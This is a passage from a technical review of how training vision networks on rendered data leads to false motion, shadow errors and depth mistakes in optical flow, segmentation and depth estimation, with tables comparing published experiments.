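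Training on rendered data could worsen errors in blank areas in two ways. FlyingThings3D contains relatively few small displacements, and its objects fly through the air, so a network trained on it alone may be biased toward predicting more motion than a security camera would record in an empty corridor. Training images without sensor noise may also train a network to rely on very faint shading, which noise hides in real footage.

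Training on rendered data also encourages a definite answer where "unknown" would be right. Because the renderer supplies a label for every pixel, the usual training penalises a wrong displacement equally whether or not the images contained enough evidence to find the right one. CoTracker3's training on rendered clips even penalises errors in the positions of hidden points, at a fifth of the weight of visible ones. This helps the tracker follow a point behind a lamp post, but it also trains it to give a position where it has no direct evidence. Some networks also output a confidence, though CoTracker3 learns its own only from rendered clips.

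Real pseudo-labels don't automatically solve this second problem, because they come from trackers that also make definite predictions on blank walls. If the trackers drift there, the fine-tuned network can learn the same drift. Rendered clips have an advantage here because the developer knows both the true motion and how much texture each surface has. The developer could reduce the penalty on blank areas or train the network to mark them as unknown.

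## How false motion becomes a false object

A wrong flow vector does harm mainly when another program relies on it. In many systems, a segmentation network uses flow to outline moving objects, and a mapping program uses those outlines to identify the permanent parts of a scene. If the flow network assigns a passing shadow's motion to a still floor, the later programs treat the floor as moving.

### From a shadow to a hole in the map

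RoMo, which Goli and colleagues built on RAFT's flow, covers every step from flow to map. In their cow example, the flow did not capture the shadow's motion. Suppose instead that a robot films a corridor while driving, a person's shadow crosses the floor, and RAFT assigns the shadow's motion to the floor beneath it.

RoMo first computes flow from one frame to the next and back, and discards any pixel that doesn't return to its starting point. The shadow passes this check, because an edge that moves 6 pixels to the right in the forward flow moves 6 pixels to the left in the backward flow. The check can also discard real objects. In one clip, an arm appears and vanishes almost instantly, and nearly all of its pixels fail the check.

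Next, RoMo compares the flow with the camera's motion, which it estimates from the flow itself. When a camera moves through a still scene, each point must land somewhere on a particular line in the next frame, called its epipolar line. RoMo gives each pixel a score of roughly half the squared distance from its line. It classifies the pixel as probably part of a moving object if the score is more than twice the average length of the frame's flow vectors. If that average is 8 pixels, the cut-off is 16, so a patch of floor that lands 6 pixels off its line scores about 18 and counts as moving. If the shadow moved along the lines instead, the patch would score close to zero and RoMo would treat it as still.

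RoMo then trains a small classifier on these labels, using features from SAM 2, a pre-trained segmentation network. Pixels with similar features tend to get the same label. If the shadowed and lit parts of the floor have similar features, the many correct labels on the lit part may outweigh the false ones, but if the shadow covers most of the visible floor, the mask may spread to the rest. If the shadow has distinct features, the mask may outline it neatly. Goli and colleagues didn't test these cases.

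Finally, a program such as COLMAP, which works out the camera's path and a set of 3D points, ignores everything under the mask. A false mask on the floor removes points that COLMAP could have used. It also leaves a hole in the map, which other frames can fill only if the shadow moves off that patch. Masks are still worth using, because on seven real scenes with moving people, RoMo's masks reduced COLMAP's error in the camera's path from 0.70 to 0.40, in arbitrary units.

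The error is easiest to catch before the mask reaches the mapping program, while the image, flow and mask are all available. A depth estimate, for example, could show that the masked patch lies flat on the floor. The finished map has only a gap, and a real person standing there would have left the same gap.

### What MP-Net needed on real video

Tokmakov, Alahari and Schmid (2016) measured how much errors in optical flow harm the masks in *Learning Motion Patterns in Videos*. Their network, MP-Net, takes a flow map and marks each pixel as moving or still. They trained it from scratch on 2,250 FlyingThings3D clips, using the renderer's exact flow. They labelled a pixel as moving if the 3D position of its surface point changed between two neighbouring frames.

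They scored the masks by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and correct masks share as a percentage of the total area they cover. A perfect mask scores 100. The estimated flow in this table comes from LDOF, a classical method.

| Test clips | Flow given to MP-Net | Added steps | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlyingThings3D | exact | none | 85.9 |
| FlyingThings3D | estimated | none | 58.7 |
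| DAVIS (real) | estimated | none | 52.4 |
| DAVIS (real) | estimated | object proposals | 63.3 |
| DAVIS (real) | estimated | object proposals and edge refinement | 69.7 |

Replacing exact flow with estimated flow lowered the score by 27.2 points on the same rendered clips. The score on real video was only 6.3 points lower still. This suggests that errors in the estimated flow caused more of the loss than the segmenter's unfamiliarity with real scenes. The comparison is rough, because DAVIS has easier motion than FlyingThings3D and marks only one object per video, even when others move. LDOF, the flow estimator, also didn't learn from renders, so the 27.2 points don't measure the effect of training a flow network on them.

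Tokmakov and colleagues found that training a smaller version of MP-Net on estimated flow lowered its DAVIS score from 46.6 to 38.1, even though this might be expected to help a segmenter tolerate such errors.

On real video, MP-Net marked two kinds of false region that hadn't appeared in the rendered training clips. The first was the patterns that a kiteboarder left on the water, which were errors because the benchmark counts only objects, even though the water really was moving. The second was places where the estimated flow was badly wrong, such as the area in front of a pram.

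To suppress these regions, they added a second network that proposes the outlines of likely objects in each frame. They combined its proposals with MP-Net's output:

p = min(m × (0.5 + o), 1)

Here m is MP-Net's motion score for a pixel, from 0 to 1, o is the share of object proposals that cover the pixel, and p is the new score. If m is 0.9, the score drops to 0.45 for a patch of water with no proposals and rises to 0.99 for a boat with 60 per cent of the proposals. The score for a shadow on a floor would also drop if the second network never proposed shadows as objects, but the false mask would remain if the network did propose the dark shape.

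The last step, a conditional random field, adjusts the mask to follow colour edges. It improves ragged outlines but can't repair large errors elsewhere. Flow from EpicFlow, a newer method, gave better masks than LDOF at first (56.9 against 52.4) but worse ones after both additions (68.0 against 69.7). Tokmakov and colleagues attribute this to EpicFlow's larger errors away from object boundaries. The last step could also make a shadow's mask look more convincing, because a shadow's outline is a colour edge too.

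IoU doesn't show how many false regions remain. Suppose the correct mask covers 1,000 pixels. A prediction that misses 200 of them and adds nothing scores 80%, and so does one that covers all 1,000 and adds 250 pixels of shadow.

### Later segmenters

In *Segmenting Moving Objects via an Object-Centric Layered Representation*, Xie, Xie and Zisserman (2022) also trained a network, OCLR, to segment from flow alone. They argue that this largely avoids the sim-to-real gap, because real and rendered flow look more alike than real and rendered pictures. Tokmakov and colleagues' results support this. When the small MP-Net learned from single colour frames, it scored 68.1 on FlyingThings3D but only 12.7 on DAVIS. When it learned from exact flow, it scored 74.5 on FlyingThings3D and 44.3 on DAVIS.

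A flow map leaves out the colour and texture that could distinguish a shadow from an object. OCLR learned from 4,000 artificial clips, in which up to three flat cut-outs move over a photograph or a real video. Some cut-outs are polygons and others have the silhouettes of real objects. If the flow network assigns a shadow's motion to a patch of floor, the patch looks much like one of these cut-outs in the flow map. OCLR would then probably outline it, as it was trained to do with the cut-outs.

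OCLR processes 30 frames at a time and learns to keep an object's outline while the object pauses or passes behind something. This could help it ignore false motion that lasts one frame, such as a jump at a keyframe. But it could also preserve a false object created by a shadow that has stopped moving. Xie and colleagues report that distractions in the background flow didn't disturb the masks in their examples, but they don't list shadows among those examples or the method's limitations.

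In a second version, they used OCLR's masks as training labels for an image network, separately for each test video. This raised the score on DAVIS from 72.1 to 80.9 but lowered the detection rate on MoCA, a set of videos of camouflaged animals, from 0.599 to 0.559, because the animals look so much like their surroundings. A false mask can also become a false label. Goli and colleagues show an example in which this version masks a stationary sign at a similar depth to a car.

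Artificial clips of this kind are still used. *Seeing as Humans Do* (2026) describes motion modules trained on randomly shaped, textured patches that move over a background image, and cites their "unambiguous motion cues" as an advantage. A shadow on a bare floor is an ambiguous cue, so such clips do little to prepare a model for it.

Other recent methods rely less on flow between neighbouring frames. *Segment Any Motion in Videos* (2025) uses long point tracks and shows one example of the method coping with reflections in water. One example isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, and the tracks may also drift on blank surfaces.

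*GMOS* (2026) introduces a network that works directly from colour video, using features from SAM 2 and a 3D reconstruction network. Of its 14,171 training videos, 10,526 are synthetic, 1,930 are real videos of moving objects, and 1,715 show people holding still while the camera moves. From the last group, the network learns not to mistake parallax, the shift of near objects against far ones, for independent motion. It probably learns little about moving shadows from these videos, because a person who holds still casts a still shadow. The synthetic videos from Kubric should be more useful for that, because their shadows move and their object masks leave the shadows out.

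*GMOS* also proposes scoring false masks directly, by counting predictions on static objects and background separately from the accuracy of masks on moving objects. A network that often outlines shadows would get a worse count, even if its masks on real objects were excellent.

### A dark object or a shadow

Some of these mistakes would remain even if no part of the system had learned from renders. Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *D2NeRF*, fitted a 3D model to each video separately, using the video's own frames and the camera's known positions. The model has a static part, a part that changes over time, and a "shadow field" that darkens the static part. Where only the static part and a shadow are visible, the brightness is

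I = (1 − ρ) × S

S is the brightness of the static surface and ρ is the fraction of light that the shadow removes. An opaque object, like the dark card in the earlier example, can look like a shadow where the floor is blank. A half-transparent black film can match a shadow with ρ = 0.5 even on a textured floor, because it halves the brightness without hiding the pattern.

Wu and colleagues call the ambiguity between a shadow and a dark moving object "unsolvable" with a single camera. The ambiguity is worst when the object is about as dark as the background or darker. In one of their examples, the shadow field wrongly treated a black sleeve and the grey top of a moving car as shadow, so those parts lost their solid shape.

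To prevent this, they penalised the shadow field more heavily in scenes that contained both objects and shadows. The model then tended to represent shadows as thin layers on top of the floor. This hardly affected their results, because they wanted to remove moving objects and their shadows together. But a robot that treated everything in the moving part as solid would mistake these layers for real surfaces.

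Frequent shadows can cause another error in a model without a shadow field. The static part absorbs the average shadow, so the floor becomes too dark. The moving part then adds a brighter surface whenever the real floor is fully lit. The model may also mistake reflections for something moving in the scene, because they change as the camera moves.

D2NeRF learns only from the video it is given, so its confusion between shadows and objects can't come from synthetic training. As with the blank wall, more realistic renders could help a network guess better but wouldn't remove the ambiguity. Wu and colleagues say that separating shadows from objects would require more knowledge of the lighting and the background texture. A second camera could also help by showing whether the dark shape lies on the floor or stands above it.

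### Detectors that see one image

An object detector that works on single images can't be misled by a shadow's motion, but could still mistake the shadow's shape for an object. Most evidence on detectors trained with renders concerns overall accuracy, which combines several kinds of error.

In *Exploring the Sim2Real Gap using Digital Twins*, Sudhakar, Hanzelka and colleagues tested which flaws in rendered training images do the most harm. They photographed household objects on a table, then rendered 3D models of them in a digital copy of the same room with matching light and camera positions. They added one flaw at a time to the renders and trained a detector on each version. The detector had already learned from COCO, a large set of labelled photographs, so it wasn't trained only on rendered data.

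The table shows mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well a detector finds objects, names them and fits boxes around them. A perfect score is 100. The matched photographs show the room that was copied, and the other two sets come from different places.

| Training renders | Matched photographs | YCB-In-the-wild | YCB-Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 81.9 | 67.2 | 37.8 |
| Ambient light cut to 10% | 81.1 | 66.4 | 38.2 |
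| Most severe holes in the 3D models | 80.0 | 55.2 | 27.4 |
| Harsh light from another place | 72.9 | 62.7 | 33.6 |
| Medium blur in the surface textures | 69.8 | 40.9 | 22.5 |
| Most severe noise in the 3D shapes | 65.7 | 20.3 | 18.9 |

Distorted shapes did the most damage on all three sets, and dimmer light did the least. Sudhakar and colleagues suggest that the network's normalisation steps compensate for an evenly darker picture. The result doesn't show that shadows are harmless, because dimming the whole image adds no new edges.

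The harsh light is more relevant because it changes where the light and dark areas fall. It lowered the score on the matched photographs by 9.1 points, but more than half of the drop came from one of the 16 objects, a pack of pudding, whose score fell from 83.8 to 4.8. The scores for several other objects barely changed.

Sudhakar and colleagues also looked at the kinds of error behind the averages. Noisy shapes mostly made the detector confuse one object with another, such as a pitcher with a coffee container, while blurred textures mostly made it miss objects. A real object was present in both cases, so neither mistake created a spurious one.

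*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reviews the wider literature on detectors that have to cope with unfamiliar conditions. It lists lighting, texture, object shape and unfamiliar distractors among the factors that affect the move from synthetic to real images, but it too gives no separate rate for invented objects. The review notes that adding a few real images often helps a great deal. One possible reason is that real images correct shortcuts, where the detector has learned to recognise an object by a rendering artifact.

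A detector can have a high mAP and still report many false objects. mAP is calculated from boxes ranked by confidence, so false boxes ranked below all the correct ones don't lower it. Suppose a detector finds all ten objects in a test set with confidences above 0.8, and also draws 50 boxes around shadows with a confidence of 0.3. Its average precision is still perfect. But a robot that accepts every box above 0.2, to avoid missing a pedestrian, would have to steer around 50 false objects.

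## Competing explanations, and the experiments that separate them

When a network trained on renders predicts motion on a still wall, people usually attribute the error to something missing from the renders.

1. The renders lacked X, for example compression artifacts.
2. The network fails on real images that contain X.
3. So the lack of X caused the failure.

Renders lack thousands of things that appear in real video, from rust to rolling shutter, so almost any failure will coincide with some absence. If a network fails on X and its training renders lacked X, it doesn't follow that the absence caused the failure. That explanation would be better supported if adding X to the renders, with correct labels and nothing else changed, reduced the failure, and if networks trained on real images containing X failed less often than networks trained on renders.

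Even these findings can mislead. Fine-tuning RAFT on undamaged KITTI frames reduced the error that JPEG compression added to its predictions, so a fix can work without adding the compression artifacts that the training data supposedly lacked. Real training images can lack these artifacts too. If the real street scenes used to train DeepLabV3 had little compression, its mistakes at low JPEG quality could have the same cause as RAFT's.

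### Five explanations and their predictions

The simplest explanation is that the training images lacked the thing the network gets wrong. The best evidence for this comes from depth estimation. *Depth Anything V2* (Yang, Kang et al., 2024) trained a network on 595,000 synthetic images to estimate depth from single images. The network misjudged the distance of a cloudy sky and placed a person's head at a different depth from the body. The training images had no people and little variety in their skies. If missing content is the cause, errors should be concentrated on whatever the training images lack, and adding rendered skies should fix the errors on skies but not those on heads.

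Another possible explanation is that the renders have the right content but lack the defects of camera images. When Yi and colleagues compressed KITTI frames with JPEG, RAFT's average error more than doubled. The scenes and their true motion stayed the same, so missing content can't explain the increase. If the missing defects are the cause, a network should fail on damaged renders as well as on damaged photographs, cope with clean photographs, and improve when its training renders receive the same damage.

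A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answer in training for a reason that doesn't hold elsewhere. In FlyingChairs, no shadow slides across a surface, so every edge moves with a surface, and training never penalizes a network that simply follows edges. The clearest sign that networks learn such shortcuts is the polygon-like shapes that appeared in the flow maps of Saxena and colleagues' diffusion network until its training included other kinds of scene. If shortcuts cause the failures, training on counterexamples should fix them even when the counterexamples look unrealistic, and adding more images like the original training set should help little.

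Weak general features could also cause these errors. An encoder trained only on rendered brick may produce features that don't match between two photographs of real brick. WAFT, the flow network that did best under changing light, fits this explanation if its encoder did come from a depth network trained on many photographs. The explanation is easy to test, because it predicts that a better encoder should reduce the errors even if the renders stay the same.

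Finally, the labels may leave the right answer unclear. A blank wall can look identical whether it moves or not, and a video editor and a robot need different flow for the same shadow. If this is the cause, networks trained on real data should make the same mistakes, and more realistic renders shouldn't help. Changing the labels should change the predictions even with the same images.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same mistake. For example, a dataset without cast shadows is missing content, and it also lets a model keep relying on edges to find objects, because training includes no shadow edges that would make this shortcut fail.

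### Adding the missing shadows

The closest experiment to a repair test for shadows is in *Optical Flow Dataset Synthesis from Unpaired Images* (Wälchli and Favaro, 2021), which made training pairs from single images. A program cut each image into small patches of similar colour, grouped neighbouring patches, and moved and warped 8 to 14 of these groups over a warped background. Because the program set every movement, the exact flow was known.

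On average, the program turned one group in five into a shadow, a half-transparent black layer that kept its own movement, but labelled the pixels underneath with the background's motion. A typical training pair therefore contained about two moving shadows, with labels that trained the network to ignore them.

The network, a RAFT model, still made the mistake on real streets. In the KITTI examples that Wälchli and Favaro show, its flow included the shadow as part of the moving car, as did the flow of a RAFT model trained on FlyingChairs and FlyingThings3D. In the cow example, by contrast, RAFT's flow in the shadow matched the ground. Perhaps the results differ because smooth asphalt offers less texture to match than a field does, but both observations rest on a few selected images.

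The result weakens the claim that these networks only needed to see some shadows, but it doesn't rule out that they needed more realistic ones. The artificial shadows had random outlines and uniform darkness, and each moved independently of everything else in the image. No training pair showed a shadow attached to the object that cast it. A network could learn to ignore detached dark patches and still treat a dark patch that touches a car as part of the car. Wälchli and Favaro also didn't train the same network without the artificial shadows for comparison, so the shadows may have helped in cases the paper doesn't show.

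One explanation is that the problem lies in the definition of optical flow. On this view, a strict definition requires brightness to match between frames, so a shadow that moves with a car should have the car's motion, and KITTI's reference data are wrong to assign it the ground's. That is a fair complaint about KITTI's scores, but it doesn't explain the network's behaviour, because its training labels also gave shadows the motion of the ground. Either the artificial shadows were too unlike real ones, or the images of the road contained too little evidence to separate the shadow from the car.

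### Changing only the encoder

Yang and colleagues tested general features more directly by training depth networks on the same synthetic images but starting from different pre-trained encoders. The table gives the networks' average error, as a percentage of the true distance, on KITTI and on NYU-D, a set of real images of rooms.

| Encoder | Error on KITTI (%) | Error on NYU-D (%) |
|---|---|---|
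| DINOv2, giant | 7.5 | 4.4 |
| DINOv2, large | 8.1 | 4.8 |
| DINOv2 with registers, giant | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| SAM, large | 10.4 | 18.6 |
| BEiT, large | 14.9 | 6.8 |
| SynCLR, large | 27.8 | 34.4 |

The choice of encoder changed the error almost fourfold on KITTI and almost eightfold on NYU-D. Differences in the renders can't explain this. DINOv2, the encoder family with the lowest error, had learned from 142 million images without depth labels, while SynCLR had learned from generated images. The encoders also differ in their training methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training on photographs.

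Based on one set of example images, Yang and colleagues write that only the giant DINOv2 encoder gave satisfactory results and that all the others generalised badly. In the average scores, though, the large version comes close behind the giant one. Size alone isn't enough, because the giant version with registers (extra inputs that the encoder can use as scratch space) did worse than the plain large one.

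The result shows that "trained only on synthetic images" describes only the source of the depth labels here, because much of the network's success came from an encoder already trained on a vast collection of other images. A developer who trained the same network from scratch on the same renders shouldn't expect the same accuracy.

Good features didn't remove the need for suitable training content, since even the giant encoder, the best of the group, failed on the sky and the head. An encoder may recognise a cloud without encoding how far away the depth network should place it.

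Tracking motion may also require more than good features. *Online Long-term Point Tracking in the Foundation Model Era* (Aydemir, 2025) found that general-purpose image encoders are a useful starting point for point tracking but lack temporal reasoning on their own, so a tracker still needs parts designed to follow a point over time. For example, a feature that identifies a patch of plaster isn't enough to determine which of many similar patches it matches in the previous frame.

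### Real images with a teacher's labels

After finding these failures, Yang and colleagues used unlabeled real images. Their giant network, trained only on synthetic images, served as a teacher by predicting depth for 62 million photographs. Student networks learned from these pseudo-labels alone. The researchers excluded from training the tenth of each photograph where the student's and teacher's predictions differed most, assuming the teacher was probably wrong there.

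The next table shows accuracy on DA-2K, a set of about 1,000 images in which a network must pick the closer of two marked points. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Encoder | Synthetic images only (%) | Pseudo-labelled photographs only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 89.8 | 95.3 |
| Base | 92.9 | 97.0 |
| Large | 96.0 | 97.1 |
| Giant | 97.4 | 97.4 |

The small network gained 5.5 points after training on real photographs labeled with the predictions of a much more capable network, so the gain could come from the photographs, the teacher, or both. The giant student, whose teacher was its own size, gained nothing on this test. Training a small student on synthetic images relabeled by the teacher could separate the two effects, but Yang and colleagues don't report such a control.

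Average scores can fail to reflect improvements on rare content, and Yang and colleagues show better predictions for their examples of the sky and the head after training on photographs. The teacher model that labeled the photographs had the same weaknesses, but it probably placed most skies correctly. A student trained on millions of skies can learn the usual answer instead of the occasional mistake. If the teacher had put every cloud too close, the student would have learned to do the same.

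The results by type of image suggest that variety mattered at least as much as realism. The small network improved most on pictures that aren't real, such as paintings, cartoons and AI-generated images, where its accuracy rose from 90.8 to 98.4 per cent. Its accuracy rose by 5.1 points on images with fog, darkness or blur, and by 4.8 points on ordinary indoor scenes. If photographs helped mainly by looking real, accuracy should have risen least on cartoons. However, some of the photograph collections may contain drawings, and the better teacher could have helped with every category.

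Adding photographs improved depth estimates on KITTI's driving scenes, even when the photographs were mostly of other things. The small network trained only on synthetic images estimated 88.9 per cent of pixels to within 25 per cent of the true distance. Adding 8.2 million driving images raised this to 91.6 per cent, while 13.1 million general images from ImageNet-21K raised it to 92.3 per cent and a set consisting mostly of rooms raised it to 91.3 per cent. A close match with the test scenes mattered more indoors. On NYU-D, the set with rooms gave the largest gain of the eight photograph sets.

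*Depth Anything 3* (2025) still uses a teacher trained on synthetic images, but aligns the teacher's pseudo-labels with real depth measurements where they exist. This can correct the overall scale of a prediction, but it can't by itself move a misplaced cloud behind a hill, particularly as depth sensors rarely measure the sky.

Point trackers use similar methods. BootsTAP, the procedure behind BootsTAPIR, trains a student model on an altered copy of a real clip to reproduce the tracks that a teacher model predicted for the original. CoTracker3 gets its pseudo-labels from several existing trackers trained on renders. In Karaev's comparison, training on real video raised the online CoTracker3's score by 5.6 points on RoboTAP but slightly lowered it on DAVIS, while BootsTAPIR scored about 5 points more than TAPIR on both. BootsTAPIR used a thousand times as many real videos as CoTracker3, so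 the gain can't depend mainly on the number of videos.

We can't tell from these gains which explanation is right, because real clips add new objects, sensor noise, compression and natural movement all at once. They also contain counterexamples to any shortcut that worked only on renders.

One objection is that students inherit their teachers' errors. Suppose that three trackers each drift off a blank wall in 10 per cent of cases, and that the student learns whatever most of them predict. If their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong in only 2.8 per cent of cases (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If all three learned the same error from Kubric, they will fail on the same walls, and the majority will be wrong in 10 per cent of cases. Picking the best teacher for each frame, as the verifier of Aydemir and colleagues does, helps only when at least one teacher is right.

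### Changing the labels and keeping the images

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of labels by training networks on the same images with two different sets of labels. They used DIML, a set of real photographs with depth labels. A network trained on the original labels scored 80.2 per cent on DA-2K, and one trained on the teacher's pseudo-labels scored 89.7 per cent. Because the photographs were identical, neither their realism nor their content can explain the 9.5-point difference.

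Real training data can be a flawed standard of comparison because its labels contain errors. Depth sensors misread glass, and stereo matching, another common source of real labels, often fails on blank or repetitive surfaces. A network trained on such labels also learns their mistakes. In a 2024 challenge on transparent surfaces, Depth Anything V2 got 83.6 per cent of the depths roughly right without training on the challenge's images. Its predecessor scored 53.5 per cent and MiDaS, an older network, 25.9 per cent. The two earlier networks had learned from a mixture of real and synthetic images. The three networks differ in other ways too, but on glass and blank walls a renderer can supply better labels than a sensor.

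Kwon, Kim and Oh (2023), in *The Devil in the Details*, tested another kind of doubtful label in optical flow. When an object moves in front of a surface, the surface is hidden in the second frame, but the renderer's label still gives its motion. Kwon and colleagues trained one RAFT model on all labels and another that ignored the labels of hidden pixels.

Leaving the hidden pixels out had mixed effects at first. On KITTI 2015, the average error rose from 7.17 to 7.88 pixels, but the outlier rate fell from 29.2 to 28.4 per cent. After both models were trained further on real KITTI frames, the outlier rate was 7.6 per cent without the hidden pixels and 8.2 per cent with them. Training a model to predict motion where the images give little evidence may therefore do some harm, though not much. Kwon and colleagues didn't test leaving out blank surfaces, which would be more relevant to false motion.

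### Realism against variety

Developers can improve rendered images by making them more realistic or more varied. Domain randomisation takes variety to an extreme. It randomly changes colours, textures, lights and layouts, often with absurd results, in the hope that the network will treat real images as one more variation. If this works, varied but unrealistic images should train a network better than realistic images that all look alike.

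Mayer and colleagues concluded in 2018 that realism is overrated, which suggests the same thing, but they used an old network and compared small differences in lighting. Later studies with RAFT offer larger contrasts.

Kwon and colleagues used no 3D graphics. They cut objects out of photographs, pasted 7 to 15 of them over another photograph, then shifted, turned and zoomed each piece and the background. The result has no lighting, no cast shadows and no depth.

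In *Learning optical flow from still images*, Aleotti, Poggi and Mattoccia (2021) used a network to estimate the depth of each pixel in a photograph. A program then moved a virtual camera through the scene, so that near objects shifted further than distant ones. The program filled the gaps that opened up behind the near objects and recorded the exact flow.

The table compares RAFT models trained on these images with models trained on the usual rendered sets and on the pairs made by Wälchli and Favaro. Sintel scores are for the clean pass.

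| Training images | Error on Sintel (pixels) | Error on KITTI 2015 (pixels) | Outliers on KITTI 2015 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlyingChairs | 2.28 | 9.85 | 37.6 |
| FlyingChairs, then FlyingThings3D | 1.47 | 5.00 | 17.4 |
| Pasted photographic cut-outs | 1.98 | 7.17 | 29.2 |
| Moved pieces of Sintel frames | 2.00 | 6.41 | 17.2 |
| Moved pieces of KITTI photographs | 2.60 | 6.17 | 16.8 |
| Photographs, all pixels at one depth | 5.50 | 10.51 | 35.5 |
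| Photographs with estimated depth | 2.63 | 3.81 | 12.4 |

Training settings varied between the studies, so small differences mean little. The two bottom rows are the most informative because they use the same real photographs, and they show that real texture was not enough without a suitable pattern of motion. With every pixel at one depth, each photograph moves as a flat sheet, and the network does no better on KITTI than one trained on flying chairs. Using estimated depth instead cut the error from 10.51 to 4.84 pixels, and also filling the gaps reduced it to 3.81.

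Kwon and colleagues also found that the error rate depended on how the pasted pieces moved. Adding zoom, which resembles driving forwards, reduced KITTI outliers from 38.8 to 29.2 per cent. In a separate test where the pieces only slid, choosing their distances evenly between 0 and 150 pixels gave 48.2 per cent outliers. Making short distances much more common, as they are in natural video, gave 41.9 per cent.

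Replacing real pictures with rendered ones made much less difference. The two middle rows in the table, both from Wälchli and Favaro, are for training sets made with the same program and the same kinds of movement. One set uses pieces of photographs of German roads, and the other uses pieces of an animated fantasy film. On real roads, the model trained on the photographs had 16.8 per cent outliers and the model trained on the film had 17.2 per cent. After longer training the difference grew to about one percentage point, still in favour of the photographs.

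Appearance still matters. The pieces that Kwon and colleagues pasted are real photographs with fine detail. Blurring them raised KITTI outliers from 28.1 to 31.1 per cent, and using four pieces instead of eight had a similar effect. Detailed, varied texture seems to help whether it comes from a photograph or a film studio, much as it did in the 2018 texture experiment.

No single training set did best on every benchmark. Training on photographs with estimated depth gave the best results on KITTI and on Virtual KITTI, a rendered imitation of it. But on HD1K, another set of real driving footage, training on flat pasted cut-outs gave a lower error (1.06 pixels against 1.44). Neither the realism of the training images nor how closely their subject matter matches the test footage predicts all three results.

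Aleotti and colleagues trained UFlow, which learns without labels by matching brightness between frames, on the real DAVIS videos. They trained a standard PWC-Net, the design that UFlow builds on, on single DAVIS frames with invented camera movements. On KITTI 2015, UFlow had 25.5 per cent outliers and PWC-Net 21.9 per cent, so real motion, shadows and noise didn't make up for the missing labels. Real video helped more when it resembled the test footage. When the training footage came from KITTI itself, UFlow had 10.0 per cent outliers and PWC-Net 22.2 per cent.

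None of these studies measured false motion, and the networks that scored best could produce more of it. In image pairs made from a single photograph, shadows, noise and JPEG patterns all move with the surfaces, as they do in FlyingChairs. A network trained on such pairs learns to treat a shadow's edge as part of the surface, like paint. It could rank first on KITTI and still report that the road is moving where a cyclist's shadow passes over it.

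### Taking appearance out of the input

If the mistakes come from how renders look, a network that never sees pixels should transfer well. *The Time Machine* (Skackauskas, Hao and Sevilla-Lara, 2026) trained such a network, TIME, on the paths of points in 250,000 Kubric scenes, about 140 hours of simulated collisions between simple objects. TIME receives a 32 by 32 grid of point tracks over 24 frames, and was trained to reconstruct three quarters of the tracks from the rest.

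A test of TIME used real clips of hands moving objects. A simple classifier trained on labelled clips used TIME's output to distinguish the actions in 14 opposite pairs, such as moving something up or down, and was right 88.5 per cent of the time. The same kind of classifier reached 89.4 per cent with V-JEPA 2, a video network trained on more than a million hours of real footage. Further training of TIME on tracks from real videos helped only slightly, as one would expect if rendered and real motion differ little.

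This agrees with the results of MP-Net and OCLR, which transferred better from flow than from colour images. But TIME doesn't show that removing appearance prevents false motion, because Skackauskas and colleagues extract the tracks from real video with CoTracker, which works from pixels. If CoTracker follows a shadow or drifts across a blank wall, TIME receives a clean-looking path and has no image to check it against. A model can also recognise whether an object went up or down when many tracks are wrong, as long as most of those on the hand and the object are right.

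### What theory can guarantee

*When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) gives mathematical conditions for a simple case, a classifier that chooses between two labels. It assumes that the same image would get the same label, or the same mix of labels, in both the distribution of real images, P, and the distribution of synthetic images, Q.

Transfer is safe if Q covers everything in P. Suppose that no kind of image is more than C times as common in reality as in the synthetic data. Writing "excess error" for the error above that of the best possible classifier, we then have

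excess error on P ≤ C × excess error on Q

If cloudy skies make up 10 per cent of real images and 1 per cent of the renders, C is at least 10. If C is 10, a classifier with 0.5 per cent excess error on renders could have up to 5 per cent excess error on real images. More synthetic data can reduce both errors.

The guarantee fails if some real images have no counterpart in Q. A sufficiently flexible classifier can then be almost perfect on synthetic images and as wrong as possible on the real images missing from Q, and no amount of testing on synthetic images will reveal the errors. This is the most exact form of the argument from absent content. It holds even if every missing image is very close to a synthetic one, as when photographs differ from renders only by faint sensor noise.

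Odunlami and colleagues recover a guarantee by limiting how fast the classifier's score, and the true score behind the labels, can change from one image to the next. Suppose the sign of a score decides the label, both scores are 2 on a correctly labelled render, and neither can change by more than 0.5 per unit of distance between images. The classifier must then be right on every image less than 4 units from that render, because both scores stay positive there. The excess error on real images can't exceed the share of them that lie outside all such zones.

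Odunlami and colleagues also tried to build the worst case. They used four image generators to recreate photographs of big cats and bears from written descriptions, producing 32,200 images. A classifier could tell the generated images from the photographs almost perfectly, so the two sets may hardly overlap. The researchers then trained networks on correct labels for the generated images and inverted labels for the photographs. One network had an error of 0.5 per cent on generated images and 99.25 per cent on photographs.

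They point out that ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a network, since theirs learned its wrong answers from real photographs. They also trained 90 architectures on generated images in the usual way. Those with lower errors on generated images mostly had lower errors on photographs too, and for one generator, the error on generated images accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the error on photographs. A good score on synthetic images is therefore useful evidence, though not a guarantee, that a network will do well on photographs.

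The images in this experiment came from generative models, not renderers, and the task was telling animals apart. Kubric's Blender renders differ from photographs in other ways, so neither the 99.25 nor the 92 per cent applies to networks trained on them. The mathematical argument doesn't depend on how the synthetic images were made, but its shared-label assumption is a problem for motion. Suppose a blank patch is still in 60 per cent of the rendered clips where it appears and in 99 per cent of the clips from a security camera. The same pixels would then have a different mix of labels in each set. A network trained on renders that covered every real image would still learn the wrong odds of motion, unless the training scenes moved as often as the real ones.

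## Detecting the failures before and during use

Developers usually test a network on examples held out from training. If the same renderer made both sets, the test can't reveal failures caused by something that neither set contains. For example, a network that has learned from FlyingChairs to treat every moving edge as a moving surface won't score worse for it on held-out FlyingChairs pairs. Adding more pairs would make the score more precise but wouldn't expose the error. Likewise, testing a tracker on Kubric clips that never passed through a video encoder can't reveal how it behaves at a keyframe.

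The held-out score is still useful because it shows whether a network merely memorised its training images. A poor score is also a warning, since Odunlami and colleagues found that networks with lower errors on generated images mostly did better on photographs too.

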